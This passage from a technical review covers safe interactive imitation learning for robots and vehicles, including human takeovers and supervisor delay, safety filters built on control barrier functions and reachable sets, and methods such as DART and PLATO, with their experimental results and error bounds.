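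*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined takeovers by ordinary drivers in everyday traffic. In 142 of the 3,662 cases with usable data, or about 4 per cent, the car came within two seconds of a collision during the five seconds after the automation disengaged.

A prompt takeover may also fail. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from robot failures, annotators marked an interval in which each failure began, because the exact moment was often unclear. People who took over from randomly chosen frames within these intervals succeeded in 88.8 per cent of attempts.

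Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger. It is better suited to a slow arm stacking blocks, where a one-second delay may do no harm.

### Showing the supervisor what comes next

Showing the supervisor where the novice is heading can reduce the delay. Cai, Peng and Zhou did this in MetaDrive in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025). Once a second, their program calculates where the car will go if the novice repeats its current action for the next ten steps, and draws this path on the screen as a row of dots. If the path leads to a collision, the human can take over before the car gets there.

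The program also extends each correction to states that the car never reached. If the human steers left instead of right, the program treats left as the better action in the next four predicted states too, and trains the novice to prefer left in all of them. This assumption is less accurate for later states, and performance fell when Cai and colleagues extended it well beyond four.

Five students with driving licences acted as supervisors, in sessions of about 12 minutes each. After 10,000 steps, of which the students drove 2,900, the novices completed 76 per cent of test drives on their own. PVP came second with 46 per cent, and HACO reached only 11 per cent after such short training. These figures again describe the trained policies. Cai and colleagues plot the collision cost of training with their method, but they compare it with other methods only on success after training and the amount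 of human help.

In further experiments, a neural network replaced the students and took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash or left the road. The novices completed 80 per cent of test drives after 6,000 steps. This supervisor never gets distracted, so the experiments did not test the effect of human delay.

A one-second preview may also be too short for a fast car. At 15 metres per second, the preview covers only 15 metres, but the car needs 19 metres to stop. A stationary obstacle would appear on the predicted path only when it was too late to brake, although the supervisor might still steer around it. A longer preview would give more warning, but predictions become less reliable as other road users move. Cai and colleagues used the simulator to predict the path. A simple formula that treats all other traffic as stationary worked nearly as well in their tests, but they haven't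 tried the method on a real vehicle.

### Attention fades as the novice improves

Early in training, frequent mistakes keep the supervisor busy. Later, the supervisor may watch for long periods without having to intervene, and people are bad at this. *Underload on the Road* summarises research on the "vigilance decrement", a decline in people's ability to notice events as they keep watch. Most of the decline happens within the first 15 minutes of a task, and it is more likely when the task demands little and the events are rare. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which target detection fell by 15 per cent during 30 minutes of monotonous work.

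The evidence from driving is more mixed. In the simulator study *Mind the road*, participants responded to hazards while driving manually or supervising partial automation. Responses did not slow overall over time, but they became slightly slower under partial automation and stayed about the same in manual driving. This fits the idea that active driving keeps people alert.

Growing trust could have a similar effect. Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers' reaction times increased with the distance the cars had driven, which they attribute to greater trust in the improving system. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds that drivers whose vigilance has declined are likely to turn to other activities. A novice that rarely fails may therefore get a slower response when it does, so takeovers can become less frequent without the remaining failures becoming less dangerous.

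### What late takeovers teach the novice

A late takeover can prevent a crash and still teach the novice the wrong behaviour. Suppose the car drifts towards a tree for three seconds before the expert swerves. HG-DAgger records the swerve but not the drift, so the next novice may learn to dodge trees at the last moment without learning to stay on course. The problem is worse for methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval, because they may label part of the drift as acceptable driving.

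Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of late takeovers with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert. They trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized datasets that differed in how late the expert took over. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Runs ended early, for example because the humanoid fell, about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

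Zhu and colleagues also used human experts in three simple driving simulations. They asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved, but the experts also delayed taking over without being told to. Sometimes an expert failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention, asks the expert to rate the lateness of each takeover from 1 (the novice had made a minor mistake) to 4 (the car had crashed or the expert could no longer save it). The program then compares short stretches of driving, treating a stretch that ended in a takeover as worse than one without a takeover, as long as the expert was at least as tolerant during the first stretch as during the second. It learns from many such comparisons to estimate how bad each action is, including actions during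 the drift that nobody corrected.

On a simulated motorway, the car crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of test drives with the resulting policy, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. The advantage was smaller at a roundabout (24 against 36 per cent) and at an intersection (40 against 45 per cent). It also depended on accurate ratings. When the program used the tolerance level the experts had been asked to show, instead of their own ratings, the motorway failure rate rose to 58 per cent. These results are for policies after training, and the experts still had to handle the late takeovers that produced the data.

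A similar problem occurs in cars already on sale. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 recordings of takeovers from Chinese cities to improve a driving model. They treated the six seconds before each takeover as suspect. Their program generated alternative paths for that period, some by moving the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and a separate network chose between the alternatives and the recorded path. They couldn't simply move every correction earlier, because some of the shifted paths left the road and some takeovers had been unnecessary.

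In simulations reconstructed from other real takeovers, the original model succeeded in 70.9 per cent of scenarios. Imitating the recordings directly raised this to 75.3 per cent, and training on the revised paths raised it to 81.6 per cent. Late corrections therefore helped even without revision, but they helped more when Ren and colleagues estimated what the driver should have done sooner.

Timing also matters when takeovers are penalized. In one test of HACO, the novice received the same penalty for every takeover. The human often reacted a moment after the mistake, when the novice might already be correcting it, so the penalty could fall on a good action. The novice learned to stay at the starting point. HACO therefore makes the penalty small when the novice's action at the moment of takeover resembles the human's.

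### One supervisor, several robots

Human gating normally requires one attentive person for each robot. Cai and colleagues describe this as an obstacle to large-scale use, as do Li, Wang and colleagues. In the study with predicted paths, the students drove for 29 per cent of the steps. If one person supervised three such robots, and each independently needed help 29 per cent of the time, two or more would need it at once about 20 per cent of the time.

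The problem shrinks as the novices improve. If ten robots each needed help 1 per cent of the time, two or more would need it at once only 0.4 per cent of the time. But the supervisor would still have to notice which one needed help. Someone who looked at each of the ten in turn for two seconds would leave every robot unwatched for 18 seconds at a time. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 270 metres in 18 seconds.

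Developers can reduce this burden by training the novice to need fewer takeovers, as HACO does, or by using a robot-gated alarm to call the supervisor. ThriftyDAgger's alarms helped volunteers supervise three simulated robots, but the simulator waited for the human, which a moving car would not do. An alarm helps only if it comes early enough, and the two cars tested in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* warned drivers only about half a second before leaving their lane.

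## Can a model of the robot's dynamics keep the novice within safe limits?

A safety filter uses a model of the robot's dynamics to check the novice's proposed action at every step. If the action would leave the robot able to avoid failure, the filter allows it. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action. For a car approaching a wall, the filter can calculate whether the car can still stop from its speed, braking power and distance to the wall, while a human supervisor has to judge this by eye. The protection depends on the accuracy of the model rather than on how well the novice has learned, so a filter could in principle work from the first rollout.

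The calculation uses reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state that a system can get to from a given start within a given time. Engineers first specify the failure set, such as all states in which the car touches the wall. Some states outside this set are already doomed, as inevitable-collision states are. The states that are neither failed nor doomed form the safe set. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, identify doomed states with the equation

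V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}.

Here ℓ(s) is the current margin to failure, such as the distance to the wall, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The simplest filter leaves the novice in control while V is positive and switches to the safest available action when V reaches zero.

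### A cart approaching a wall

Control barrier functions allow a filter to correct the novice gradually instead of waiting for the edge of the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set by a function h of the robot's state, which is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts inside the set stays there. At each step the filter picks the action closest to the novice's proposal that satisfies the condition.

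Suppose a cart is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at speed v and can brake at up to b. Distance alone would be a poor choice for h, because it ignores how far the cart travels while braking. A better choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain if the cart braked fully from now on. If the cart accelerates at u, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

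The table gives the limit for a cart moving at 2 metres per second, with b = 2 metres per second squared and α = 1.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 (full braking) |

If the novice tries to speed up 2 metres from the wall, the filter makes the cart brake at half power instead.

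### Finding the safe set of a real robot

The cart has two state variables and a one-line formula for h. Most robots have no such formula, and computing V on a grid quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and needs 10²⁸ points.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that avoid this computation by using a known backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. In one method, the program simulates the novice's policy for one control interval, followed by the backup. If the simulated robot avoids failure and ends in a state known to be safe, the novice may act. If not, the robot carries out the backup, which the program already verified in the previous check.

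Kim and colleagues point out that this method often intervenes unnecessarily, because it tests whether the backup would work rather than whether the novice would have been safe. If the car could not have stopped before an obstacle, the method may override a novice that is correctly steering around it.

A filter with a good model can protect even a very poor policy. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested an undertrained driving policy in four simulated traffic scenarios, running it five times for 30 seconds in each. The policy averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions, depending on the scenario. With the filter, it had no collisions in any run. The policy came from reinforcement learning, but the filter would treat a second-round DAgger novice the same way.

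### TubeDAgger

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, used reachable sets to build a gate for DAgger. Their gate compares the robot's state with the states the expert could have reached by the same moment in a run:

1. Before training, a program called GoTube picks starting states from the surface of a small ball and runs the expert from each.
2. For every time step t, it fits an ellipsoid around the states the expert reached. It allows for starting states it has not tried by estimating how fast neighbouring runs drift apart, and it samples more runs until it reaches a chosen confidence level.
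3. The sequence of ellipsoids forms a tube through time. Each has a centre cₜ, a radius rₜ and a matrix Aₜ that describes its shape.
4. During training, the program calculates ρ = ‖Aₜ(sₜ − cₜ)‖/rₜ, which is 0 at the centre of the tube and 1 at its surface. The expert takes over when ρ exceeds a threshold β₊ and hands back control when ρ falls below a lower threshold β₋.

The two thresholds come from LazyDAgger, but the tube replaces that method's learned prediction of the discrepancy between the novice's and expert's actions. This lets the novice act differently from the expert as long as it stays near the expert's usual course.

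Lemmel and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. They compared it with LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger on four standard control tasks, with five runs of each method. The table shows the average number of changes of control before the novice could solve the task alone, with the trained novice's median reward in brackets.

| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
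| Ant (four-legged walker) | 242 (8,013) | 220 (8,066) | 187 (7,740) |
| HalfCheetah | 536 (10,197) | 109 (10,790) | 84 (9,135) |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 (8,651) | 0 (8,666) | 0 (9,360) |
| Single pendulum | 1,426 (1,000) | 284 (1,000) | 32 (1,000) |

TubeDAgger needed far fewer changes of control than LazyDAgger on three tasks. On the ant task, LazyDAgger's count had a standard deviation of 201 across runs, so the difference there could be due to chance. Lemmel and colleagues say that TubeDAgger maintained the same reward, but on HalfCheetah its reward was 10 per cent below LazyDAgger's and 15 per cent below EnsembleDAgger's. An appendix table of the same measure gives very different counts, such as 10 changes of control for the ant instead of 187.

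TubeDAgger's experiments did not include SafeDAgger, so the two can be compared only indirectly, through LazyDAgger's earlier results. The experiments also did not measure failures during training on any of the four tasks. In a separate example, with a point moving through a walled two-dimensional space, the joint reward of expert and novice stayed level throughout training. The experiments therefore support the claim that TubeDAgger interrupts the expert less often, but they barely test whether it makes training safer.

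TubeDAgger also claims to avoid the need to tune thresholds for each task. On some tasks, its results varied less with the thresholds than LazyDAgger's did, but the choice still mattered. On HalfCheetah, the reward was 7,338 with β₋ = 0.5 and β₊ = 0.8, but −340 with β₋ = 0.9 and β₊ = 1.

The tubes have a confidence level of 80 per cent, so at a given moment the ellipsoid has at least an 80 per cent chance of containing every state the expert could have reached. This holds only if the run begins inside the initial ball and the robot behaves like the system on which GoTube ran the expert. The program must also track how far into the run the robot is. If the robot pauses for two seconds, the gate compares its state with the wrong ellipsoids.

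The 80 per cent confidence level limits only the risk that the tube is too narrow, which would make the gate call the expert unnecessarily. It does not limit the more dangerous error of a tube that is too wide, which leaves the novice in control in places the expert would never go. Lemmel and colleagues suggest an optional check that the tube does not overlap any known unsafe states, but the robot may still reach a state outside the unsafe set from which it cannot avoid entering it. They also describe how to compute a second tube for the trained novice. If this tube lies entirely inside the expert's, the novice is as safe as the expert with a stated probability, but this guarantee applies only to the final policy.

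### Adding the filter only after training

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) filters a policy's output with a safety layer that moves any unsafe action into a set of safe ones. The paper showed that adding this filter only after training, though easier, can make the policy a much worse imitator.

Their analysis compares how often the imitator and the demonstrator visit each state and take each action there, averaged over a run of T steps. Suppose training brings these two distributions to within ε of each other, and no state costs more than c. If the layer was active during training, the imitator's total cost differs from the demonstrator's by at most

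2εTc,

which is linear in T. If the layer was absent during training, the difference can grow as

min{εT², T} × c,

up to a constant factor. The growth is quadratic until it reaches the maximum possible cost, as in the classic bound for behavioural cloning.

Adding a filter to a policy creates a new policy. If the filter is active during training, ε already includes any errors the imitator makes in the states the filter sends it to. If the filter is added later, ε describes a policy that will never run by itself, and the combined policy may reach states it wasn't trained on.

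Geiger and Straehle give the example of a driver who always follows the car in front at a constant distance. An imitator trained without a safety layer does the same, except that at each step it accelerates with a small probability δ. This brings it dangerously close to the other car, but it has learned to drop back and soon returns to the right distance. If a safety layer is then added, it forbids the dangerous approach, so once the imitator has accelerated, its only safe action is to pull onto the hard shoulder. It never went there during training, so it hasn't learned to rejoin the road and stays on the shoulder for the rest of the run.

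With δ = 0.001, the imitator without a layer is out of position for about 0.3 steps in a 100-step run and 0.6 in a 200-step run. With the layer added afterwards, the figures are about 5 and 19, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the error. Over 500 steps, the car is out of position for an average of 107 steps with the layer and 1.5 without it. The layer still prevents the car from getting dangerously close to the one in front, so the quadratic error reflects worse imitation of the demonstrator rather than more crashes.

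The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a demonstrator whose actions the layer would never change. It also takes ε as given, although the layer may make training less stable and a small ε harder to achieve.

Geiger and Straehle tested the idea on recordings of motorway traffic, replacing one car with an imitator while the others followed their recorded paths. Imitators without a safety layer crashed or left the road in 11 to 22 per cent of runs. None with a layer did, whether it was active during training or added afterwards. After four seconds, the imitators with a layer added afterwards were at most 5 per cent further from the human driver's position than those trained with it, a gap Geiger and Straehle call rather narrow. Four seconds may be too short for a quadratic effect to show.

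The theorem concerns a different training method, but the same reasoning applies to DAgger. If a filter is active during DAgger's rollouts, the novice visits the states in which it will later have to act with the filter on. The filter should then stay on after training, because the dataset will contain few examples from outside the limits it enforced.

### Filters on real arms and a humanoid

On real robots, engineers have mostly added filters to policies after training. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, filtered imitation policies on an arm working close to people. Their program, PACS, turns each short sequence of movements the policy outputs into a path. It then uses limits on human speed and acceleration to compute everywhere a person's hand or head could be in the next moments. If the arm could not stop in time, PACS slows or halts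 it while keeping it on the path.

The arm had to sort blocks while a person reached into the same space, take blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth (a printed face in the measured trials). Without the filter, the robot violated the safety limits 56 per cent of the time, and every rollout contained a violation. With the filter, it never violated them, and it completed 80 per cent of tasks, compared with 79 per cent without it. In the sorting task, the arm violated the limits if it was moving when a collision was possible, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean an injury or even contact.

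Römer and colleagues also tried a control barrier function on the sorting task. With it, the real robot completed the task in only 43 per cent of rollouts, compared with 80 per cent with PACS. The barrier function pushed the arm away from the person and into positions that no demonstration had covered. As with the car on the hard shoulder, the policy often could not recover. PACS avoids this problem by changing only the arm's speed, which the policy doesn't receive as an input.

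Other filters have reduced violations without always eliminating them:

- *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applied a barrier function to policies from reinforcement learning. On a real humanoid, constraint violations fell from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, and on a real arm they fell to zero.
- *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) filtered vision-language-action models. Collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of episodes, while task success hardly changed.

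None of these experiments measured violations while a DAgger novice was learning on a real robot.

### What the filter needs to know

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the floor is slippery, so the cart can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared instead of the 2 that the model assumes. If the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, a filter that waits until the last moment its model allows will start braking 1 metre from the wall, and the cart will hit the wall at 1 metre per second. Ames and colleagues note that a barrier function steers the robot back towards the safe set if noise or model errors carry it outside. That helps if the robot has exceeded a speed limit, but it can't undo a collision.

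Engineers can correct the model with data from the robot. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) does this with a procedure like DAgger's. Each round runs the robot with the current filter, adds the results to a growing dataset and refits the model. The controller relies more on the corrected model with each round, but the first experiments depend on the uncorrected one.

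The filter also needs a definition of failure and a way to perceive it. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) notes that classical filters assume known dynamics and structured environments, which are rare in the field. Failure is harder to define when the task requires contact, as when a robot feeds someone. Römer and colleagues therefore limited the energy of an impact to 0.001 joules for the fork and 0.265 joules for unconstrained contact with a hand. Each new tool or body part may need its own limit. If a policy sees only camera images, the robot's state may also be unknown, and *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) calls filtering directly from images an open challenge.

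Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy approached that challenge by learning the model too. Their world model is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. People label the images that show a failure, and the program then approximately solves the equation for V inside the world model. On a real robot arm picking up an open bag of sweets, where failure meant spilling them, the resulting filter reduced the failures of a weak imitation policy by 63.6 per cent.

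A later study, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, found that this filter often prevented spills by stopping the arm from lifting the bag at all. It had learned V mostly from cautious actions, so its estimates were poor for the actions an imitation policy would propose. Training on both kinds of action and smoothing the boundary between safe and failed states raised the rate of safe task completion from 38 to 80 per cent.

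Learned filters lose the formal guarantee. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy say that even a perfect solution for V would guarantee safety only within the robot's own representation of the world. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds that a world model can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations, so the filter may classify a dangerous state as safe. Early novices are especially likely to reach such states. In reinforcement-learning experiments, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) recorded no violations during training with a filter that simulated a backup manoeuvre at each step. A filter based on a learned value reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

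### Leaving the novice room to learn

A strict filter makes training safer but gives the novice less experience, as a high β does in DAgger. Lemmel and colleagues expect a very narrow tube to reduce their method to behavioural cloning.

Pua and Khadiv (2024), in *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC*, measured both sides of this trade-off on a simulated four-legged robot. The expert was a program that repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the robot. In their method, LocoSafeDAgger, the expert took over for at least two seconds whenever the robot went outside hand-chosen limits, such as a body tilt of 25 degrees. They compared this method with a version of DAgger adapted to legged robots.

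The failure rate with LocoSafeDAgger exceeded 5 per cent only in the first of ten rounds, although its rollouts were twice as long as DAgger's. When DAgger halved the expert's share of control each round, its failure rate exceeded 5 per cent in every round after the second. The rates are not quite comparable, because LocoSafeDAgger's failures included only breakdowns of the expert's planning program. Reducing the expert's share by only a fifth each round produced novices that were less robust and followed speed commands less accurately, which Pua and Khadiv attribute to too little exploration.

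In LocoSafeDAgger, the expert was in control only about 10 per cent of the time, and the novice withstood harder pushes than a behavioural clone. But a fixed tilt limit is not a calculated safe set, since a robot tilted by 20 degrees and rotating quickly may already be certain to fall. Pua and Khadiv suggest training a network to predict failures so that the expert can take over earlier, and relaxing the limits as training progresses to give the novice more varied experience.

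## Can a robot learn to recover from errors without the novice driving it?

Gates and filters restrict the novice while it drives, whereas other methods don't let it control the real robot until training is over. The novice still needs examples of recovery, so the errors have to come from another source, such as random noise in the expert's commands, a planner that moves partway towards the novice's actions, a simulator, or a person who makes mistakes on purpose.

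### Adding noise to the expert's commands

In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) let the expert drive while a program added random noise to each command. If the noise turns the wheel left, the car drifts and the expert steers it back. The program stores the expert's command, not the noisy one the car carried out, so the novice learns to correct the drift without copying the noise.

The noise should resemble the errors the novice will make, which nobody knows before training. DART estimates them in rounds:

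1. The expert gives some demonstrations.
2. The program trains a novice on all the data so far.
3. It computes what the novice would have done in the recorded states and compares this with what the expert did. The novice's actions never reach the robot.
4. It fits Gaussian noise to the differences. The covariance Σ̂ is the average of (π̂(s) − π⋆(s))(π̂(s) − π⋆(s))ᵀ, so a novice that is often wrong about steering and rarely about speed produces noise mainly in the steering.
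5. It rescales the noise to Σ = αΣ̂/(T tr Σ̂), where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances. The expected total squared deviation over a run is then α, a guess at the trained policy's final error.
6. The expert demonstrates again with this noise, and the cycle repeats.

Rescaling is necessary because the novice makes smaller errors in the expert's states than it will make in its own. The noise also differs from those errors because the program draws it independently at each step. A novice that always steers 2 degrees too far left would add up 50 degrees of error over 25 steps. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees typically adds up to only 10 degrees, so the expert demonstrates smaller recoveries than the novice will need.

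Laskey and colleagues bound the difference between the novice's total loss on its own runs and its total loss on the noisy demonstrations. If the surrogate loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the difference over T steps is at most T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of runs and is zero if they are identical. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the novice departs from a deterministic expert, and adding noise makes it finite. But the total loss cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only if D is below 2. Over 500 steps, the divergence must therefore average less than 0.004 per step.

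The experiments are stronger evidence. On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART's final policies performed as well as DAgger's. On the hardest task, a humanoid with 17 motor commands, DART reduced the expert's reward during training by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 per cent less than the expert. Under those policies, the humanoid was presumably falling over.

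Four people then taught a real Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and 30 more with each method. Policies trained with DART succeeded in 79 per cent of tests, compared with 49 per cent for behavioural cloning. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72 per cent, perhaps because the people found it harder to control the robot. This experiment did not include DAgger.

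DART still carries some risk because the robot carries out the noisy commands and the expert can respond only afterwards. When a robot is feeding someone, even a small jolt could be dangerous. Reducing the noise near the mouth would protect the person but would also remove the examples of recovery where accuracy matters most.

### A planner that stays close to the novice

Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, used a planner as the expert. It predicts the robot's motion with a model of the dynamics, and replans at every step. The planner always flies the robot, but it takes the novice's preferences into account by choosing the policy π that minimises

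Jₜ(π | s) + λ KL(π(· | s) ‖ π̂(· | o)).

The first term is the expected cost of the rest of the run. The second measures how much the planner's choice of action differs from the novice's, given the novice's sensor readings o. With λ = 0 the method is behavioural cloning, and as λ grows it approaches DAgger with the novice in full control. The training label is always the action the planner would have chosen with λ = 0.

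The planner approximates the cost by a quadratic function, so its action is roughly a weighted average of the action it would take alone and the novice's. Unlike DAgger's β, the weights adapt to the drone's surroundings. Suppose the planner alone would steer 10 degrees right and the novice 10 degrees left. In open space, where a detour adds little to this cost, the planner's action might have a weight of 0.2, and the drone steers 6 degrees left. Beside a tree the weight might be 0.9, and the drone steers 8 degrees right.

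Kahn and colleagues proved that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + uT√ε + uT(T + 1)√(εη),

where u is the recoverability constant, ε limits the divergence between the novice and the labels, and η limits the divergence between the driving planner and the novice. The last term accounts for training on the planner's states instead of the novice's. It grows as T² unless η shrinks as 1/T². With η that small, the bound grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does.

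This requirement conflicts with safety. For T = 500, 1/T² is 0.000004, so if the planner's and novice's actions follow Gaussian distributions of the same width, their means can differ by at most 0.3 per cent of a standard deviation. A planner held that close to the novice would make the same error and hit the tree. Kahn and colleagues raised λ from zero until the planner's cost began to rise, so the linear bound is not guaranteed to hold for the settings that kept the drone safe.

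In simulation, PLATO trained a drone to fly through a winding canyon at 6 metres per second and a dense forest at 2. It averaged less than one crash per training round, about the same as the planner flying without regard to the novice. DAgger crashed substantially more often once β fell, although a carefully chosen schedule for β reduced the number of crashes. In another test, the simulation switched from canyon to forest halfway through training. DAgger then crashed many times because its novice had learned only about canyons, while PLATO still averaged less than one crash per round.

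Each round lasted two minutes, so "less than one crash" could still mean many crashes per hour. PLATO is only as safe as its planner, which needs a reasonable model of the drone's dynamics and accurate knowledge of its position and surroundings during training.

### Crashing in a simulator

PLATO's planner knew the drone's full state, while the novice received either 30 laser distances or a camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. Teacher–student training divides information the same way. Developers first build or train a teacher in a simulator, where it has exact information about positions, speeds and friction. The student then acts using only simulated sensor data, while the teacher labels the states the student reaches.

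This is DAgger in a setting where crashes do no damage. The 80 per cent loss of reward that DAgger incurred with the humanoid would be unacceptable on hardware, but in a simulator it wastes only computing time. Park and colleagues also relied on crashes being harmless when they trained their simulated humanoid.

The risk moves to the first run on a real robot. The student may fail there if the teacher responded to something the student cannot sense. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. If a teacher takes 20-centimetre steps on ice and 40-centimetre steps on concrete, and the two surfaces look alike, a student trained to minimise squared error will take 30-centimetre steps on both. More rounds of DAgger would not help, but a student that remembers its last few steps might notice that its feet are slipping.

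The simulator may also respond differently from the real robot. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed two systems that show how badly this can go. Each settles down if nobody acts, and each has an expert that removes deviations immediately. For one choice of constants, a deviation of 1 in a certain direction would, without any action, become 1.2 at the next step in the first system and −0.95 in the second, so the first expert subtracts 1.2 and the second adds 0.95. If a student learns in the second system and then runs in the first, a deviation of 1 becomes 1.2 + 0.95 = 2.15. An initial deviation of 0.001 exceeds 2 after ten steps, although the student was perfect in training.

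This is an extreme case, because real simulators seldom get the direction of a response wrong. Developers commonly vary friction, masses and delays during training so that the student learns to cope with a range of robots. That helps only if the real robot falls within the range, so a student trained in a simulator still needs a cautious first trial, where gates and filters remain useful.

### Inventing or staging a recovery

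A program can also create recovery examples from ordinary recordings, as Pomerleau did with shifted camera images. Suppose a recording shows a gripper moving from 10 to 11 centimetres along a table. The program can add an imaginary state at 9 centimetres with the label "move 2 centimetres forward", which returns the gripper to the recorded path. Creating this example poses no danger, but the label's accuracy depends on the program's model of how the robot moves. This label works for a gripper in free space but may fail for one pressing against a cup. If the policy uses a camera, the program must also produce a realistic image of the imaginary state.

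Alternatively, a person can put the robot in an awkward position and demonstrate how to recover. As with DART, the recording should leave out the mistake, or the novice will learn to make it. The labels reflect the robot's real behaviour, including contact, but the person has to guess which mistakes the novice will make.

A simulator can replace some of this guesswork. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, let a policy fail at assembling simulated furniture and marked the moment when someone should have intervened. They then reset the simulator to that moment and recorded the expert's correction. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections, which mainly taught the policy to avoid basic failures such as missed insertions.

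### When ordinary recordings are enough

All these methods assume that the novice needs recovery data. Foster and colleagues challenged this assumption by proving that behavioural cloning can avoid the T²ε penalty. They analysed whole runs instead of single steps. The novice and a deterministic expert visit the same states until they first disagree. If p is the probability that they disagree at least once in a run, the extra cost is therefore at most Tp, because no run can cost more than T.

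Minimising the logarithmic loss selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. With n recordings and a finite policy class Π, this bounds p, the probability of an error somewhere in the run, at the order of log|Π|/n, however long the runs are. The older analysis applied that bound to the error rate at each step, so the probability of an error somewhere in a run of T steps could be T times as large.

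With probability 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most 8T ln(2|Π|/δ)/n. For a million candidate policies, T = 500 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls to 1 after about 70,000 recordings. The bound for Li and Zhang's interactive method reaches 1 after about 30,000 labels when u = 3, but each label comes from a separate novice rollout. Both figures are worst-case limits, so the comparison is rough, but interaction saves less here than one would expect from the difference between T² and T.

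The result has several conditions:

- The policy class must contain the expert. Otherwise the part of the error that no amount of data removes can still grow as T².
- The same policy, or at least shared parameters, must serve at every step. With an unrelated policy for each step, cloning again needs on the order of T² recordings, and DAgger does better if u is small.
- The expert must be deterministic. A random expert can also require on the order of T² recordings, but in the worst case interaction does not reduce that number.

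Even under the first condition, Foster and colleagues found problems in which interaction helps greatly. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can learn just the correction. In another, a state that the expert never visits shows which policy is right. DAgger has no advantage there because it doesn't explore to find that state, but a method that deliberately explores learns the right policy almost immediately.

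### When the recordings hide the correct response

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the novice to match the expert exactly for most runs. Simchowitz and colleagues show why this requirement fails for continuous actions. Suppose an expert's action is a smooth function of a number between 0 and 1, and a learner sees the exact action at n random points. The learner can predict the action elsewhere to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it has zero chance of matching the action exactly. Every run then contains disagreements from the start, so p is 1.

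Whether these tiny disagreements matter depends on how the system responds to them. In the two systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, the expert keeps deviations in the critical direction at zero, so recordings from both systems look the same. The recordings therefore don't show whether a cloned policy should add or subtract a correction. Under any smooth policy that matches the recordings and uses only the current state, the deviation grows by at least 5 per cent per step in one of the two systems, making it more than 130 times as large after 100 steps.

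Such a failure can also be hard to detect beforehand. In a simulation of this kind of system, the clone's error on unseen recordings fell during training, but the clone performed worse in use. Random commands, which a stable system damps out, eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies did.

For systems that may be unstable, the lower bound doubles with each step until it reaches a fixed limit. No method can avoid this using only ordinary recordings. This is a reason to collect recovery data, but that doesn't mean the novice must drive. In the pair of systems above, a small push in the critical direction would be enough, because the expert's response would show whether to add or subtract.

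### Chunking and noise

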